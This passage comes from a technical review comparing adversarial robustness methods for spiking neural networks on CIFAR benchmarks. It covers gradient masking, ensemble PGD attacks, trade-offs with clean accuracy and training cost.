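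One test on the checklist is whether an attack with an unlimited budget succeeds almost every time. *MPD-SGR* counts a fall to 10% accuracy, the level of random guessing, as a pass. But an attacker who knows the true label should be able to push accuracy below 10%. PGD at only 8/255 reduces the accuracy of undefended networks to almost zero.

Two other results are more convincing. Under attacks through average firing rates, which do not use the triangular surrogate, VGG-11 reached 27.18% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with *MPD-SGR* and 3.37% with the orthogonal correction. Gaussian noise, which uses no gradient, lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 17.41 points with *MPD-SGR* and by 48.09 points with the orthogonal correction. *MPD-SGR* therefore appears to add some real stability, but its accuracy under a strong attack is unknown.

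Liu and colleagues ran ensemble attacks, including one that combined three surrogate shapes with the rate gradient and another that tried 30 widths of the triangular surrogate. The results below are for ten-step PGD against VGG-11 on CIFAR-10.

| Attack gradient | SNN-RAT | Adversarial training | Gradient sparsity with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training surrogate | 16.16% | 21.32% | 33.67% |
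| Four-gradient ensemble | 11.53% | 18.18% | 30.54% |
| 30 widths | 11.87% | 16.16% | 27.06% |

Of these methods, gradient sparsity has the best evidence that its gain does not come mainly from gradient masking. Combined with adversarial training, it loses 6.61 points under the wider search but still leads adversarial training alone by about 11 points. On WideResNet-16, the combination kept 36.74% accuracy under a 50-step ensemble attack, compared with 14.62% for adversarial training alone and 11.70% for gradient sparsity alone. Uniform noise of up to 0.1 had almost no effect on a network trained with gradient sparsity alone, lowering its accuracy from 86.57% to 86.33%.

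The evidence for TGO is weaker. Without adversarial training, accuracy for WideResNet-16 on CIFAR-10 fell from 11.67% under seven-step PGD to 0.45% under 40 steps. The random noise also makes robustness harder to measure, because each attack gradient depends on one random draw. A stronger attacker averages the gradient over many draws, but Wang and colleagues did so in only one set of tests, with three draws per step.

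In those tests, on CIFAR-100 with WideResNet-16 and adversarial training, TGO was 4.45 points more accurate than gradient sparsity under seven-step Auto-PGD. At 40 steps the lead was 0.33 points, with accuracies of 7.53% and 7.20%. A multi-targeted PGD attack reduced TGO's lead from 4.35 points to 0.07. These figures come from the rerun that appears to understate gradient sparsity's performance, so TGO may have no advantage over gradient sparsity against strong attacks.

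### Gradient sparsity and clean accuracy

*MPD-SGR* also reports that a stronger penalty raises robustness but lowers clean accuracy. A larger η leaves fewer potentials within range of the surrogate derivative, which weakens the attack but obstructs the gradients that train the network. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern when they penalised the input gradient directly. Raising λ from zero to 0.008 on CIFAR-10 increased accuracy under ten-step PGD from zero to 16% and lowered clean accuracy by about seven points.

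The attacker's gradient for the pixels and the optimiser's gradient for the first layer's weights pass through the same later neurons, so small surrogate derivatives in those neurons shrink both.

The results suggest that the trade-off is only partly a training problem, so a better surrogate or schedule would not remove all of it. Although TGO delays most of its penalty until late in training, adding the margin alone still lowered clean accuracy by six to seven points. A network with small slopes or a small weight gain also responds less to real differences between images.

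However, the loss of clean accuracy is not fixed. On CIFAR-100 without adversarial training, *MPD-SGR* is more accurate than gradient sparsity on both clean and attacked images, which suggests that sparse gradients alone do not determine the balance between the two. A method that merely hides the gradient lowers clean accuracy without making the network more stable. Clean accuracy should therefore be compared only with robust accuracy measured under an ensemble attack.

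### Combining a weight constraint with the alternatives

Constraints on weights and potentials could complement each other, since the attacker's gradient depends on their product. A weight limit could also stop a network from avoiding the potential penalty by scaling everything up. Wang and colleagues tested this kind of combination by adding SNN-RAT's weight regulariser to TGO with adversarial training:

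| Network and data | Change in clean accuracy | Change under PGD, 7 steps | Change under PGD, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-16, CIFAR-10 | −0.83 | +12.07 | +13.02 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-100 | −0.29 | +6.01 | +2.31 |
| WideResNet-16, CIFAR-100 | −0.27 | −1.99 | −2.14 |

The first result shows a much larger effect than the regulariser usually has on adversarial training, but the last shows that combining the two can also hurt. Batch normalisation may explain part of the inconsistency, because its learned scale can still grow when the stored weights are orthogonal. The attacks in this table also did not average over the noise.

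Ding, Pan and colleagues also combined the weight regulariser with their penalty on disturbed potentials, with mixed results under 40-step PGD. Liu and colleagues used weight decay in all their networks, but did not vary it or add the orthogonal correction. A useful next experiment would be to train two networks with gradient sparsity, one with that correction and one without, and attack both with the same ensemble.

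For now, someone who needs the most robustness and can accept a large loss of clean accuracy should start with gradient sparsity and adversarial training together. The combination is slow to train. On VGG-11, Liu and colleagues measured 583 seconds per epoch, compared with 459 for five-step adversarial training, 193 for gradient sparsity alone, 134 for SNN-RAT and 65 for ordinary training.

A weight constraint is still sensible when training time is short or the neuron cannot be changed, for example because a chip supports only one fixed firing rule. The orthogonal correction needs no second pass through the network, double backpropagation or record of membrane potentials, and it adds no randomness at inference. It is best used as a low-compute addition to adversarial training, kept only if it improves accuracy under an ensemble attack on the network in question.
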